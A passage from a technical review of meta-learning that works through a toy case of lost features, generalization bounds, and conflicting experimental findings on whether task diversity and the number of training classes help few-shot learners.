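The effect of a lost feature is easiest to see in a case small enough to solve by hand. Let every input have three features, x₁, x₂ and x₃, which are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. A task is a set of three weights, and the correct answer is

$$y = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + w_3x_3.$$

Every training task has w₃ = 0. One task might have the weights (1, 0, 0) and another (2, −1, 0). The meta-learner chooses which features to keep, and the inner loop estimates their weights from the support set. No single set of weights solves all the tasks, so the learner has to use its support sets, just as it does with shuffled labels.

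A learner that keeps only x₁ and x₂ can solve every training task perfectly. Keeping x₃ would not lower the training error, so any mild pressure towards a simpler network will remove x₃. Adding more training tasks with w₃ = 0 would not change this, however many were added.

Now give this learner a new task with the weights (1, 1, 1). The best answer it can produce is x₁ + x₂, which leaves x₃ as an error it can't reduce. The mean squared error of that answer is the variance of x₃, which is 1. If the inner loop fits the two weights by least squares to K examples, the expected error for K > 3 is

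$$1 + \frac{2}{K-3}.$$

Five examples give an error of 2, 13 give 1.2, and 103 give 1.02. The error never drops below 1. A learner that had kept all three features would reach zero error with only three examples, because the answers contain no noise.

This is a pure case of learner overfitting. The inner loop works properly and gets more accurate with each example, but the outer loop has discarded a feature that the new task needs. Real networks rarely lose a feature completely, and a method like MAML can adjust its features a little during the inner loop, so the error floor is usually less strict than it is here.

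### What the generalization bounds require

A generalization bound is a proven limit on how much worse a learner can do on new data than on its training data. Baxter (2000), in *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning*, introduced the model that most meta-learning bounds still use. In that model, an environment is a probability distribution over tasks. The learner gets n tasks drawn independently from the environment, with q examples of each, and then faces a new task from the same environment.

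Two things can go wrong. With few examples per task, the learner misjudges the training tasks themselves. With few tasks, it misjudges the environment, however well it knows the tasks it has seen. Baxter's theorem therefore needs both numbers to be large. To keep the error on new tasks within ε of the training error with probability 1 − δ, it asks for at least

$$n \geq \frac{256}{\varepsilon^2}\,\ln\frac{8\,\mathcal{C}}{\delta}$$

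tasks, where 𝒞 measures how many substantially different ways of learning the system can choose between. The requirement is severe. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, it comes to about 130,000 tasks even if 𝒞 has its smallest possible value of 1. That many tasks are sufficient but not necessary, and real systems manage with far fewer.

Baxter's main example also suggests what to count as a task. In it, deciding whether a character is an A or something else is one task, so an environment of characters has as many tasks as characters. By that count, CIFAR-100 has 60 tasks for a learner rather than quadrillions.

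Later bounds have the same two parts. The one in *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Meta-Learning and Applications* (2020) shrinks like 1/√n + 1/√q. Yin and colleagues prove another in *Meta-Learning without Memorization*, as the justification for their information penalty. It belongs to the PAC-Bayes family, in which the price of a model depends on how far training has moved it from a reference fixed in advance. With probability at least 1 − δ,

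$$E_{\text{new}} \leq E_{\text{train}} + \left(\sqrt{\frac{1}{2(q-1)}} + \sqrt{\frac{1}{2(n-1)}}\right)\sqrt{D_{\text{KL}} + \ln\frac{n(q+1)}{\delta}}.$$

Here, E_new is the expected error on new tasks, q is the number of queries per task, and D_KL is the same measure of stored information as in the penalty. The task term is the part that contains n, multiplied by the last square root. The table gives the task term's value when n is the number of training classes, q = 100 and δ = 0.05. Errors range from 0 to 1, so a value above 1 provides no guarantee.

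| Dataset | Training classes, n | √(1/(2(n−1))) | Task term, D_KL = 0 | Task term, D_KL = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 60 | 0.092 | 0.31 | 2.93 |
| Omniglot | 963 | 0.023 | 0.09 | 0.73 |
| CASIA | 6,356 | 0.009 | 0.04 | 0.28 |
| MS-Celeb-1M | 99,000 | 0.002 | 0.01 | 0.07 |

A D_KL of zero means that the network has learned nothing from its training tasks. A value of 1,000 is still tiny for a real network, which has many thousands of weights. About 240 weights as precise as the one in the previous section, which contributed 4.1, would add up to 1,000.

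The task term and the measured gap both fall from CIFAR-100 to Omniglot to CASIA, but the term does not predict the size of the gap. At D_KL = 1,000, the part of the bound that depends on q adds another 2.3 for each of the four datasets, which makes the complete bound vacuous for all of them.

Using the number of classes for n is also only an approximation. The proof assumes n independent tasks, but each 20-way task combines 20 classes. Counting only episodes with no class in common would give n = 3 for CIFAR-100, and a factor of 0.5 instead of 0.092. Counting all 800,000 episodes would give a task term of about 0.03 for every dataset at D_KL = 1,000, which could not explain the differences between datasets. The number of classes is a sensible choice between these extremes, but no theorem here shows that it is the right one.

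### Do the training tasks cover what a new task needs?

The number of tasks can't be the whole answer, because the toy learner failed with any number of them. Tripuraneni, Jordan and Jin (2020), in *On the Theory of Transfer Learning*, add a condition that captures what was missing. They assume that all tasks depend on the same underlying features. Take any set of features a learner might end up with, and measure the extra error from using it in place of the true features. Let d_train be that extra error averaged over the training tasks, and d_new the extra error on the worst new task. The training tasks are (ν, ε)-diverse if, for every possible set of learned features,

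$$d_{\text{new}} \leq \frac{d_{\text{train}}}{\nu} + \varepsilon.$$

Any flaw in the features that would hurt a new task also shows up in training when ν is large, but a serious flaw can go almost unnoticed there if ν is small.

Suppose the training tasks in the toy case did use x₃, but weakly, so that w₃² averages 0.01. Dropping x₃ then raises the average training error by only 0.01 but raises the error on the task (1, 1, 1) by 1. The ratio is 100, so for this task ν can be no larger than 0.01. In the original version, dropping x₃ does not raise the training error, so ν is zero.

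With K labelled examples of the new task, Tripuraneni and colleagues show that the excess error is at most of order

$$\frac{1}{\nu}\sqrt{\frac{C(\mathcal{H}) + n\,C(\mathcal{F})}{nq}} + \sqrt{\frac{C(\mathcal{F})}{K}},$$

leaving out logarithmic factors. C(ℋ) is the complexity of the shared features, and C(ℱ) is that of the small part that changes from task to task. The first term is the cost of imperfect features, and ν divides it. The second is the cost of learning the new task from K examples.

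This bound has nq, the total number of examples, in the denominator, so more examples of each training task can reduce the error from imperfect features. In the earlier general framework, that error fell only with the number of tasks. If the tasks are diverse, a few of them with plenty of data are enough. In the toy case, a learner could get everything it needs from the three tasks (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), but not from a million tasks with w₃ = 0.

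Few classes are therefore harmful because they tend to leave out some features, not because of the count itself. But the count does limit how much the tasks can cover. When each task is a set of weights on r features, n tasks can cover at most n directions, so ν is zero whenever n is smaller than r. Adding more photographs to the same tasks doesn't raise this limit.

The theorem fits image classification only loosely. It assumes that inputs have the same distribution in every task, but a task about lemons and buses contains different pictures from one about owls and violins. It also assumes that a perfect set of shared features exists and that the network can represent it. Nobody knows ν for a real dataset, because computing it would require the true features, so the condition is more useful for explaining how failure can happen than for predicting when it will.

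*Transformers as Algorithms* (2023) extends the same condition to in-context learning. A model can have unlimited data from a few tasks, reach the minimum training error and still improve little on new tasks.

### Newer bounds

Newer theory gives tighter bounds, mostly by making better use of each independent task. *Generalization Bounds For Meta-Learning* (2021) notes that earlier bounds for methods like MAML were often vacuous for deep networks, and gives a non-vacuous bound for a randomized version of MAML. This bound was tighter by orders of magnitude in most of the paper's few-shot tests. *Learning to Infer* (2026) proves a bound for squared error that shrinks like 1/n instead of 1/√n, up to factors for complexity and confidence. Here n is again the number of independent tasks, and extra observations within a task don't increase it. Halving the penalty therefore takes twice as many tasks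 instead of four times as many. The proof works because the random variation in the excess error shrinks as the network approaches the best solution.

*Is Meta-Learning Out?* (2025) compares meta-learning with ordinary classification under a limited labelling budget. Meta-learning gets the tighter upper bound on error when each task has few classes and few examples compared with the total number of classes, but a tighter bound does not mean a lower error. *Provable Data Scaling Law for Meta Learning via Complexity Minimization* (2026) still describes uniform convergence, one major approach, as tending to give loose bounds for deep networks. None of these results predicts the 77 points on CIFAR-100.

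### Two hundred functions, or no limit

Researchers can vary the supply of tasks more freely when they generate the tasks than when they draw them from a collection of photographs. In *Does MAML Only Work via Feature Re-use?*, Miranda, Wang and Koyejo (2021) trained MAML on artificial regression tasks. Each task was a function computed by a small neural network with random weights. The learner saw a few points on the function, with inputs between −1 and 1, and had to predict others.

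With 200 such functions, the validation error rose while the training error kept falling, and the same thing happened in more than 30 experiments. With an unlimited supply of functions, the two errors fell together and were indistinguishable.

Memorization overfitting is an unlikely cause. All 200 functions take inputs from the same range, so an input doesn't determine which function it belongs to, and a fixed model can't fit them all. Miranda and colleagues also measured how much the network's features changed during the inner loop, on a scale from 0 to 1. The change was 0.36 for networks trained on the 200 functions, compared with about 0.1 in an earlier study of MAML on miniImageNet. The networks trained on the 200 functions adapted strongly to their support sets but still did worse on new functions. This may be because they had learned to identify which of the 200 functions a support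 set came from. Identifying one of 200 functions takes less than eight bits of information, far less than describing an unfamiliar one.

However, the experiment changed both the number of tasks and the kind of task. The 200 functions came from random networks, while the unlimited supply consisted of sine waves from the original MAML paper. Those sine waves differ only in height and horizontal shift, so they are probably much easier to learn. Training on 200, 2,000 and 20,000 functions from the same random networks would separate the two effects and would be easy to run. The result fits the idea that a limited supply of tasks causes meta-overfitting, but it is weaker support than the paper's conclusion suggests.

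### When fitting the training tasks perfectly does no harm

In theory, a learner can also fit its training tasks perfectly, including their noise, and still do well on new ones. Statisticians call this benign overfitting. *Understanding Benign Overfitting in Gradient-Based Meta Learning* (Chen, Lu and Chen, 2022) starts from the observation that, with MAML, networks with around 6 million weights trained on 1 to 3 million examples generally beat smaller networks on few-shot image tasks. This suggests that spare capacity doesn't always lead to harmful overfitting.

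Chen, Lu and Chen analyse a linear version of MAML with more weights than examples in all the training tasks combined. Many starting points then fit the training data exactly, and they study the one with the smallest weights because gradient descent tends to find it. They prove that, under three kinds of condition, its excess error can approach zero as the data and the number of weights grow.

For fitted noise to do little harm, the inputs must vary mainly along a few directions, far fewer than the total number of examples, so that the learner can estimate those directions well. There must also be a very large number of weak directions, so that the fitted noise spreads thinly over them and hardly affects predictions. The input data must not differ too much from task to task either, because such differences multiply the damage done by noise. In simulations, the excess error rose both when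 the weak directions became stronger and when the tasks became less alike.

These conditions are stricter than those for ordinary training on pooled data, and Chen, Lu and Chen conclude that overfitting is more likely in meta-learning. In one sentence of their discussion they write that benign overfitting is more likely in MAML, but this looks like a slip because it contradicts both the conditions and the conclusion. If ordinary training overfits benignly, MAML does too when its inner-loop step size is small enough.

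The analysis does not show that a learner with 60 classes avoids the gap, because it draws training and test tasks from the same distribution and assumes that the tasks' true weights vary equally in every direction. That assumption rules out the toy case, in which the training tasks never used the third feature. The result is also about linear models, although it may fairly describe systems that keep a fixed feature network and meta-train only the last layer.

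"Benign" also refers to the excess error, not the gap. A learner that fits noisy training tasks exactly has zero training error, but its error on new tasks can't fall below the noise. The gap can therefore stay wide even when the learner is about as good as possible. In practice, larger networks helped MAML in the results that Chen, Lu and Chen cite, but a larger image network hurt the Transformer on Omniglot.

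## What counts as task diversity, and does more of it always help?

Researchers who have tested whether diverse training tasks help a meta-learner have reached opposite conclusions, partly because they mean different things by "diversity". At least five meanings are in use:

| Measure | What it describes | miniImageNet, 5-way tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Number of classes | How many classes the training tasks draw on | 64 |
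| Number of distinct tasks | How many different sets of classes the learner can meet | 7.6 million |
| Distance between tasks | How different two typical tasks are | 0.06 to 0.12, on a scale explained below |
| Variety within an episode | How different the classes in one task are from each other | Depends on how tasks are drawn |
| Coverage of the test tasks | Whether training rewards the features that new tasks need | Unknown |

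These measures can move in opposite directions. A training set of 1,000 dog breeds has many classes and gives about 8 trillion possible 5-way tasks, but the tasks are alike, and each contains five similar animals. A set of ten classes that includes an owl, a teapot and a bus gives only 252 such tasks, but the classes within each task differ greatly. The dog breeds are probably better preparation for telling wolves from foxes, and perhaps neither set would help much with telling makes of car apart.

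### How the diversity coefficient works

Miranda, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *The Curse of Low Task Diversity*, proposed a measure of the distance between tasks, which they call the diversity coefficient. It relies on Task2Vec, an earlier method that turns a task into a list of numbers. The calculation has five steps:

1. Draw a task of five classes with 20 images each. There is no need to separate support images from queries.
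2. Pass the images through a fixed network, called the probe network, and train only its final layer to tell the five classes apart.
3. For each weight $w_i$ of the probe network, compute
$$F_i = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{\partial}{\partial w_i} \log p(y \mid x, w)\right)^2\right],$$
where x is an image from the task and y is a label drawn from the network's own predictions. These values are the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix. A large value means that a small change to that weight would change the answers on this task a lot.
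4. Treat the list of values as the task's position, and compare two tasks u and v by their cosine distance, $1 - \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \lVert v \rVert}$.
5. Average this distance over many pairs of tasks.

Suppose the probe network had only three weights, and three tasks gave the lists (4, 1, 0), (3, 2, 0) and (0, 1, 4). The first two tasks depend mostly on the same weight, so the distance between them is 0.06. The third depends mostly on a different weight, so its distances from the first two are 0.94 and 0.87. The diversity coefficient is the average of the three distances, 0.62.

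Miranda and colleagues drew 500 tasks from each dataset, which make 500 × 499 / 2 = 124,750 pairs. They repeated the calculation with two sizes of probe network, each either trained on ImageNet or left with random weights:

| Probe network | miniImageNet | CIFAR-FS |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, trained | 0.117 | 0.100 |
| ResNet-18, random | 0.096 | 0.103 |
| ResNet-34, trained | 0.100 | 0.085 |
| ResNet-34, random | 0.062 | 0.064 |

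They conclude that both datasets have low diversity, because cosine distance here runs from 0 to 1.

The choice of probe network, though, nearly doubles miniImageNet's score, from 0.062 to 0.117, and changes which dataset ranks as more diverse. MiniImageNet scores higher with the trained networks, and CIFAR-FS scores slightly higher with the random ones. Scores are therefore comparable only when they come from the same probe network.

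It is also unclear what counts as a low score. A distance of 1 would require two tasks to depend on entirely separate weights, which is hardly possible when both consist of images passing through the same early layers. A follow-up paper, *Is Pre-Training Truly Better than Meta-Learning?* (Miranda, Yu and colleagues, 2023), measured 20 image benchmarks with the trained ResNet-18. The scores ran from 0.106 to 0.188, and most of the highest came from benchmarks that combine several datasets. MiniImageNet scored 0.119, near the bottom of that range, but the top score is less than twice as high.

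For meta-overfitting, the coefficient's main weakness is that it barely changes with the number of classes. TieredImageNet has 351 training classes, more than five times as many as miniImageNet, but its coefficient is 0.124, compared with 0.119 for miniImageNet. The coefficient measures the average distance between two tasks, which stays about the same when more classes of the same kind are added, even if the learner has many more distinctions to learn. Omniglot scored 0.167, almost as high as the 0.173 of Meta-Dataset, which combines ten datasets of photographs, sketches and handwriting.

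The published error bars are also too narrow. The 2022 figures have 95% intervals of about ±0.00002, as if the pairs of tasks were independent, but each task appears in 499 pairs. In the follow-up, the interval for miniImageNet with the same kind of probe network is about a hundred times as wide.

### Does diversity decide whether meta-learning beats ordinary training?

Miranda and colleagues developed the coefficient to explain why several groups had found that a plain classifier, trained on all the training classes at once, could match or beat elaborate meta-learners. At test time, this method freezes the classifier's features and fits a new final layer to the support set. The 2022 paper calls it transfer learning and the 2023 paper calls it pre-training.

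In the 2022 study, both methods used the same network and optimizer and trained until they stopped improving. On 5-way 5-shot miniImageNet tasks with a five-layer network, MAML scored 62.4% and transfer learning 60.1%, with overlapping confidence intervals. Results were similar on CIFAR-FS and with a larger network, apart from one comparison in which transfer learning did worse. Varying the network's width did not produce a clear difference in performance either. The two methods learned quite different features in their middle layers but made very similar final predictions. Miranda and colleagues suggest that the methods performed similarly because task diversity was low, but the two datasets have similar diversity, so the results can't show what happens when it is high.

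The follow-up fills that hole with 21 benchmarks, split at a diversity of 0.146, roughly the average. It expresses each difference as an effect size,

$$d = \frac{\text{mean accuracy of pre-training} - \text{mean accuracy of MAML}}{\text{pooled standard deviation across tasks}}.$$

The average effect size was 0.09 in favour of pre-training on the low-diversity benchmarks and 0.105 in favour of MAML on the high-diversity ones. Both are well below 0.2, which is conventionally considered small. A difference of one percentage point in accuracy typically corresponded to an effect size of about 0.06, so these averages amount to between 1.5 and 2 percentage points.

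The high-diversity result is weaker than it looks. Miranda and colleagues averaged only 24 of their 42 comparisons, leaving out the 18 in which the methods differed by one percentage point or less. Averaging all 42 published effects gives 0.035 in favour of MAML, or about half a point. Sixteen of the 42 come from a single dataset, tested with networks of eight widths, and the other 26 average almost exactly zero.

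Effects varied far more between individual datasets than between the two groups. The largest effect for pre-training was 1.33, on textures, and the largest for MAML was 1.04, on birds. These datasets have nearly the same diversity coefficient (0.129 and 0.120), so something other than diversity must explain most of the difference between them.

Neither paper settles whether low diversity widens the accuracy gap between training and held-out tasks. Both compare the held-out accuracy of two methods, but the gap also depends on accuracy on the training tasks.

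### Using the same support images every time

Setlur, Li and Smith (2020) tested the gap directly in *Is Support Set Diversity Necessary for Meta-Learning?*. Before training, they chose a few photographs of each class at random and used them as its support set whenever the class appeared in a training episode. They still drew queries from all the photographs, and they tested with ordinary random support sets.

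With five examples per class, the fixed pool reduces the number of ways to choose the support images for one miniImageNet class from about 640 billion to one. Only 320 of the 38,400 training photographs are ever used as support images, but all 64 classes remain and can still appear in any combination.

Accuracy on new classes rose in all twelve comparisons in the main table, by between 0.3 and 1.9 points. The methods were prototypical networks and two that fit a simple classifier to the support set, and the datasets were miniImageNet, CIFAR-FS and FC-100. Some results:

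| Dataset and test | Method | Random support sets | Fixed support images |
|---|---|---|---|
| miniImageNet, 5-shot | Prototypical network | 76.3% | 77.3% |
| miniImageNet, 1-shot | Prototypical network | 60.7% | 61.3% |
| CIFAR-FS, 5-shot | Prototypical network | 83.7% | 84.0% |
| FC-100, 5-shot | Support vector machine | 54.3% | 55.1% |

Gains this small are hard to trust on 20 test classes, but repeated training runs make chance a less likely explanation. Over five runs on CIFAR-FS, each with a different set of fixed images, average 1-shot accuracy rose from 71.5% to 72.2%, with a standard deviation between runs of about 0.4. At the least, removing most of the variety in the support sets did not reduce these networks' accuracy.

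However, the method lowered the accuracy of a smaller, four-layer network on miniImageNet from 69.7% to 67.3%. Setlur and colleagues suspect that it suits only networks with plenty of spare capacity, but they tested three architectures, too few to be sure.

They also compared losses on training and test tasks, using random support sets for both. The learner with fixed support images had a higher training loss and a lower test loss, so less diversity in the support images narrowed the gap. Part of that narrowing came from the higher training loss, which is no benefit in itself.

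Why the test loss fell is still unclear. In one pair of runs that Setlur and colleagues examined, the training loss of the learner with fixed support images was more sensitive to small changes in the weights. The popular idea that networks generalize better when this sensitivity is low predicts the opposite. Another statistic, based on how much the gradients vary between examples, tracked the gap in all three cases they checked.

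### Training on the same few tasks

The broadest case against task diversity comes from Kumar, Deleu and Bengio (2022), in *The Effect of Diversity in Meta-Learning*. They trained six methods on four datasets and changed only how the training tasks were drawn. The methods were MAML, Reptile (a simpler relative of MAML), prototypical networks, matching networks, the SVM-based MetaOptNet, and CNAPs, in which a second network adjusts the classifier based on the support set.

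Training uses batches of tasks, usually 32 at a time, and the outer loop makes one update per batch. In ordinary uniform sampling, every task in every batch is a fresh random draw. Kumar and colleagues compared this with seven alternatives. Four restrict diversity:

- One task for the whole of training, always with the same five classes.
- One batch of tasks, drawn at the start and repeated for the whole of training.
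- One new task per batch, repeated to fill the batch.
- Batches that contain a single task.

In all of these the images keep changing, and Kumar and colleagues shuffled the labels to discourage memorization.

The other three samplers are meant to raise diversity. One fills half of each batch with the hardest tasks seen so far. The other two use a determinantal point process (DPP), which is more likely to pick sets of classes that are far apart in a feature space. A set's probability is proportional to the squared volume that its classes' feature vectors span. For two vectors of length 1 at an angle θ, the squared volume is sin²θ, so two classes whose vectors point the same way are never picked together, and pairs at right angles are the most likely. The static version takes its feature vectors from a network trained beforehand, and the dynamic version from the network being trained.

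Four of the methods show the pattern on miniImageNet. The scores are accuracies on 5-way 1-shot tasks from new classes, in percent:

| Sampler | MAML | Prototypical network | MetaOptNet | CNAPs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 48.9 | 48.6 | 55.0 | 64.5 |
| One task throughout | 36.7 | 37.8 | 36.6 | 46.5 |
| One batch throughout | 48.8 | 47.3 | 53.5 | 60.9 |
| One new task per batch | 48.2 | 47.7 | 50.6 | 64.1 |
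| Single-task batches | 41.8 | 41.4 | 39.1 | 45.5 |
| Half hard tasks | 48.3 | 47.5 | 47.1 | 59.6 |
| Static DPP | 48.1 | 47.2 | 52.7 | 63.3 |
| Dynamic DPP | 49.0 | 46.7 | 48.3 | 61.4 |

In the third row, a learner trained on only 32 different sets of classes did nearly as well as one that could draw on 7.6 million. Five of the six methods scored between 0.1 and 1.7 points lower with the smaller number. None of the samplers designed to raise diversity gave a clear improvement on this dataset. In the 2022 version of the paper, Kumar and colleagues conclude that task diversity doesn't seem to offer any benefit, and question whether meta-learners make good use of extra data.

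A prototypical network trained on a single 20-way Omniglot task, with about 400 drawings of 20 handwritten characters, scored 85.8% on 20-way tasks with new characters, compared with 93.7% under uniform sampling. MetaOptNet scored 88.4% when trained on the single task and 90.2% under uniform sampling.

### How many classes were in the repeated tasks?

Repeating a batch restricts the number of distinct tasks severely, but it doesn't necessarily restrict the number of classes. A random 5-way task leaves out any given miniImageNet class with probability 59/64. The expected number of classes that appear somewhere in a batch of B tasks is therefore

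$$64\left[1 - \left(\frac{59}{64}\right)^{B}\right].$$

On average, a batch of 32 tasks contains about 59 of the 64 training classes, but only about 300 of the 2,016 possible pairs of classes appear together in a task. Accuracy hardly suffered when training repeated one such batch. This is good evidence that the learner doesn't need to see every combination of classes, but little evidence of how many classes it needs.

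The sampler that repeats one new task within each batch restricts classes even less. It limits the tasks in each batch but not the pool of classes over a whole training run, so after 100 batches it would almost certainly have used all 64.

Training on a single task throughout limits the pool to five classes, and all six methods lost between 9 and 18 points on miniImageNet when trained this way. The number of photographs also fell, from 38,400 to 3,000, so the smaller number of classes may not explain the whole loss.

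CNAPs lost 3.6 points from repeating a batch, more than any other method. It trained with batches of 16, and by the same formula, a repeated batch of that size contains about 47 of the 64 classes. This smaller pool of classes may explain the larger loss, but CNAPs is also a very different method, which could be the reason instead.

The case against diversity is stronger on tieredImageNet. A batch of 32 tasks contains only about 129 of the 351 training classes, yet five of the methods scored just 0.2 to 1.6 points lower when trained on one such batch repeatedly. This is possibly because the 129 classes still cover most of the 20 training super-categories, so the missing classes would mostly have been similar to those included. CNAPs, which was limited to about 72 classes, scored 5 points lower.

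A small drop in accuracy can also be a large relative increase in error. On 5-way Omniglot, repeating one batch lowered MAML's accuracy from 98.4% to 97.2%, so its error rate rose by about three quarters, from 1.6% to 2.8%. The repeated batch contained at most 160 characters, a small share of the training set.

The largest losses came on Meta-Dataset, where a repeated batch of 16 tasks could contain at most 80 of a very large number of classes:

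| Test images | Method | Uniform | One batch throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers | CNAPs | 65.1% | 42.0% |
| Traffic signs | CNAPs | 52.8% | 39.7% |
| Omniglot | Reptile | 86.1% | 72.1% |
| Omniglot | Prototypical network | 77.8% | 70.9% |
| Traffic signs | Prototypical network | 39.0% | 38.1% |
| Flowers | MAML | 30.3% | 35.9% |

MAML went against the trend and often improved, but it had learned little to begin with. With uniform sampling, it scored only 22% to 25% on most parts of Meta-Dataset, where guessing gives 20%. A general claim that a few repeated tasks are enough does not fit these results. In the abstract of the conference version, Kumar, Deleu and Bengio (2023) make the milder claim that extra diversity sometimes hinders a model and brings no significant improvement.

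The paper's diversity score partly explains the confusion. It measures the volume that feature vectors span within batches and across a few batches. When scores on Omniglot are scaled so that uniform sampling gets 1, all four restricted samplers get about 0. A sampler that eventually uses every class can therefore get the same score as one that only ever uses its first five classes.

Learners trained on single-task batches scored far below those trained with uniform sampling, but each batch also contained much less data. When Kumar and colleagues trained these learners for longer, the prototypical network reached 48.6% on miniImageNet, the same as with uniform sampling. MAML reached 45.8% and remained 3 points behind. The original gap seems to have come from too little training, at least for the prototypical network.

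One result from Kumar and colleagues is still odd: on a sine-wave regression problem with five examples, MAML had a lower error after training on one repeated task (0.79) than after uniform sampling (0.94). A fixed network could store a single wave, so one would expect this training to teach it almost nothing about adapting to others. With ten examples, uniform sampling had the lower error (0.50 against 0.54), but Kumar and colleagues consider that difference too small to be significant.

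### Why might extra variety within a task do harm?

The static DPP sampler raised Kumar and colleagues' diversity score to almost 13 times that of uniform sampling. On miniImageNet, it lowered accuracy for all six methods, by 0.7 to 2.3 points. On tieredImageNet, it raised accuracy by 1.9 points for matching networks, lowered it by 1.3 points for CNAPs, and changed it by less than a point for the others.

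Choosing classes that are far apart can make the tasks too easy. A network can tell an owl from a bus and a lemon using only coarse features, but it needs finer ones to tell five kinds of owl apart. Snell and colleagues proposed that training on 20 classes at a time helps because it forces the network to make finer distinctions, and easier tasks would have the opposite effect. A DPP also changes only how often the existing classes appear, without adding new ones. If it keeps choosing the same unusual classes, the learner gets less practice on the rest.

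Kumar and colleagues offer another explanation, based on Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that holds within each of several groups reverses when the groups are combined. For example, two clouds of points may both slope upwards, but if the second is further right and much lower, a single straight line fitted to all the points slopes downwards and describes neither cloud. If the clouds lie close together, the best line follows the slope they share. By analogy, very different tasks might lead a limited network to a compromise that fits none of them well.

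The analogy is incomplete because a meta-learner's inner loop can fit a separate line to each cloud instead of one line to all of them. But the tasks share features, and a small network may not have room for all the features that very different tasks need. If this were the main cause, the harm should shrink as the network grows, which would be easy to check.

### Diversity as what the tasks don't share

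Datta, Hengartner and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Insight into Meta-Learning via Predictor Subspace Characterization*, define diversity as the part of a task that the other tasks can't help with. In their linear model, each task is a set of p weights, β, that splits into two parts:

$$\beta = Za + e.$$

Z contains k directions that all tasks share, and a is the task's own position along them, with variance 1 in each direction. The remainder e covers the other p − k directions, with a smaller variance φ in each. Datta and colleagues use φ as their measure of diversity. The share of the total variation that lies in the common directions is

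$$\frac{k}{k + \varphi(p-k)}.$$

With 100 weights and five shared directions, this share is 84% when φ is 0.01, 34% when φ is 0.1, and about 10% when φ is 0.5. It falls quickly because even a small amount of private variation in each of the other 95 directions adds up. As φ approaches 1, the weights come to vary equally in every direction, so the shared directions no longer differ from the others.

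Datta and colleagues show, by proof and simulation, that this share, the number of tasks and the number of examples per task all affect how well a learner recovers the shared directions. How well the learner recovers them in turn affects how well it predicts on a new task. Even a learner that knew the shared directions perfectly would have to estimate the private part of each new task from its few examples.

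Diversity in this sense makes learning harder, while the diversity condition of Tripuraneni and colleagues makes it easier. The two results are compatible because they concern different directions. Tripuraneni and colleagues ask whether the training tasks vary along all the shared directions. Datta and colleagues assume that the tasks vary equally along these directions and ask how much they vary outside them. Good training tasks would vary along all the shared directions and little outside them.

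### Similarity to the test tasks

The most recent experiment on diversity is in seismology. For *Meta-Learning to Address Data Shift in Time Series Classification*, Myren, Parikh and Klein (2026) built 243 simulated tasks by varying five properties of the earthquake source and the ground across three levels each. Each task has 420 five-second recordings, half of them pure noise and half noise with a faint simulated signal added. The learner has to tell which recordings contain a signal.

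Myren and colleagues measured how similar two tasks are by training a separate network on each and comparing the networks' internal representations. They grouped the tasks into a tree by similarity, held out one large branch of 102 tasks for testing, and used the other 141 for training and validation. A second test used 35 tasks made from real earthquake recordings.

They then trained Reptile and a first-order version of MAML with two samplers. One chose training tasks uniformly, and the other gave each branch of the tree equal weight so that a large group of similar tasks would not dominate. The second sampler lowered accuracy on the simulated test tasks but raised it on the real recordings.

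The similarity between training and test tasks explains both results. Equal weighting happened to shift training away from tasks like the simulated test tasks and towards tasks like the real recordings. For example, suppose 90% of the training tasks are of one kind and 10% of another. Weighting the two kinds equally gives five times as much practice on the rarer kind, which is useful if the test tasks resemble it and wasteful if they resemble the common kind.

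This explanation fits Sbai and colleagues' bird experiment, in which 100 bird species prepared a prototypical network better than thousands of general classes. But the evidence from seismology is limited, because with only two samplers and two test sets, many other differences could produce the same pattern. The similarity measure is also imperfect, since learners adapted to the real recordings more slowly than the measured similarity would suggest. Myren and colleagues changed only how often each task in a fixed collection appeared in training, and they note that the results may differ with more or fewer tasks, so their finding leaves open whether a larger collection would help.

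When the test tasks are unknown, it is hard to choose training tasks that resemble them. A wide range of training tasks may then be the best choice, because at least some are more likely to be similar to the test tasks.

### Which disagreements are about facts?

Most of the disagreement over whether diversity helps comes from defining it differently. Setlur and colleagues reduced the variety of support images, while Kumar and colleagues mostly reduced the number of combinations of classes. Neither set of results contradicts the finding that the gap was largest on the dataset with the fewest classes. Diversity also has nearly opposite meanings in the two linear theories.

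The 2022 paper by Miranda and colleagues and its 2023 follow-up disagree about whether MAML or ordinary pre-training works better when task diversity is high. The 2022 paper also used artificial tasks, in which the learner had to tell which of several normal distributions a point came from. On these tasks, the two methods did equally well when diversity was low, and pre-training pulled ahead as diversity rose. In the follow-up, MAML did better on the high-diversity benchmarks. Both papers defined diversity the same way, so a difference in definition doesn't explain the conflict. The artificial tasks may be a poor model of images, or the true difference between the methods may be close to zero and depend on the dataset.

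The benefit of more classes seems to vary a good deal between datasets. In Sbai and colleagues' experiment, going from 64 classes to 6,000 added about 15 points to a prototypical network's accuracy, an average of 2.3 points per doubling. At that rate, shrinking tieredImageNet from 351 classes to 129 would lower accuracy by about 3 points. With Kumar and colleagues' repeated batches, most methods lost half that or less. The comparison is rough, because the number of photographs and the test also differed.

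The effect of repeated tasks on the gap is unknown. Kumar and colleagues' results tables list accuracy only on held-out tasks. A learner that meets the same 32 tasks throughout training can probably fit them more closely than one that keeps getting new combinations. If so, repetition would widen the gap even where accuracy on new classes hardly changes.

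## How many tasks does a sequence model need before it learns new ones?

Artificial tasks are better than photographs for answering this question. An image dataset is limited to the classes its makers collected, and nobody can calculate the best possible prediction for a photograph. If each task is instead a random list of weights, an experimenter can choose the exact number of training tasks, such as 64 or 65,536, and calculate the ideal prediction with a formula. Most of these experiments use Transformers that learn in context, the kind of model that had an 83-point gap on CIFAR-100.

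### Recognising a task or inferring it

A sequence model can use its support set in two ways. It can store the training tasks in its weights and use the examples only to recognise which of those tasks it has been given, or it can infer the task from the examples, whether or not the task is new. Both give low error on training tasks, but recognition fails on new ones. Recognition is a form of learner overfitting, so a check for memorization would miss it.

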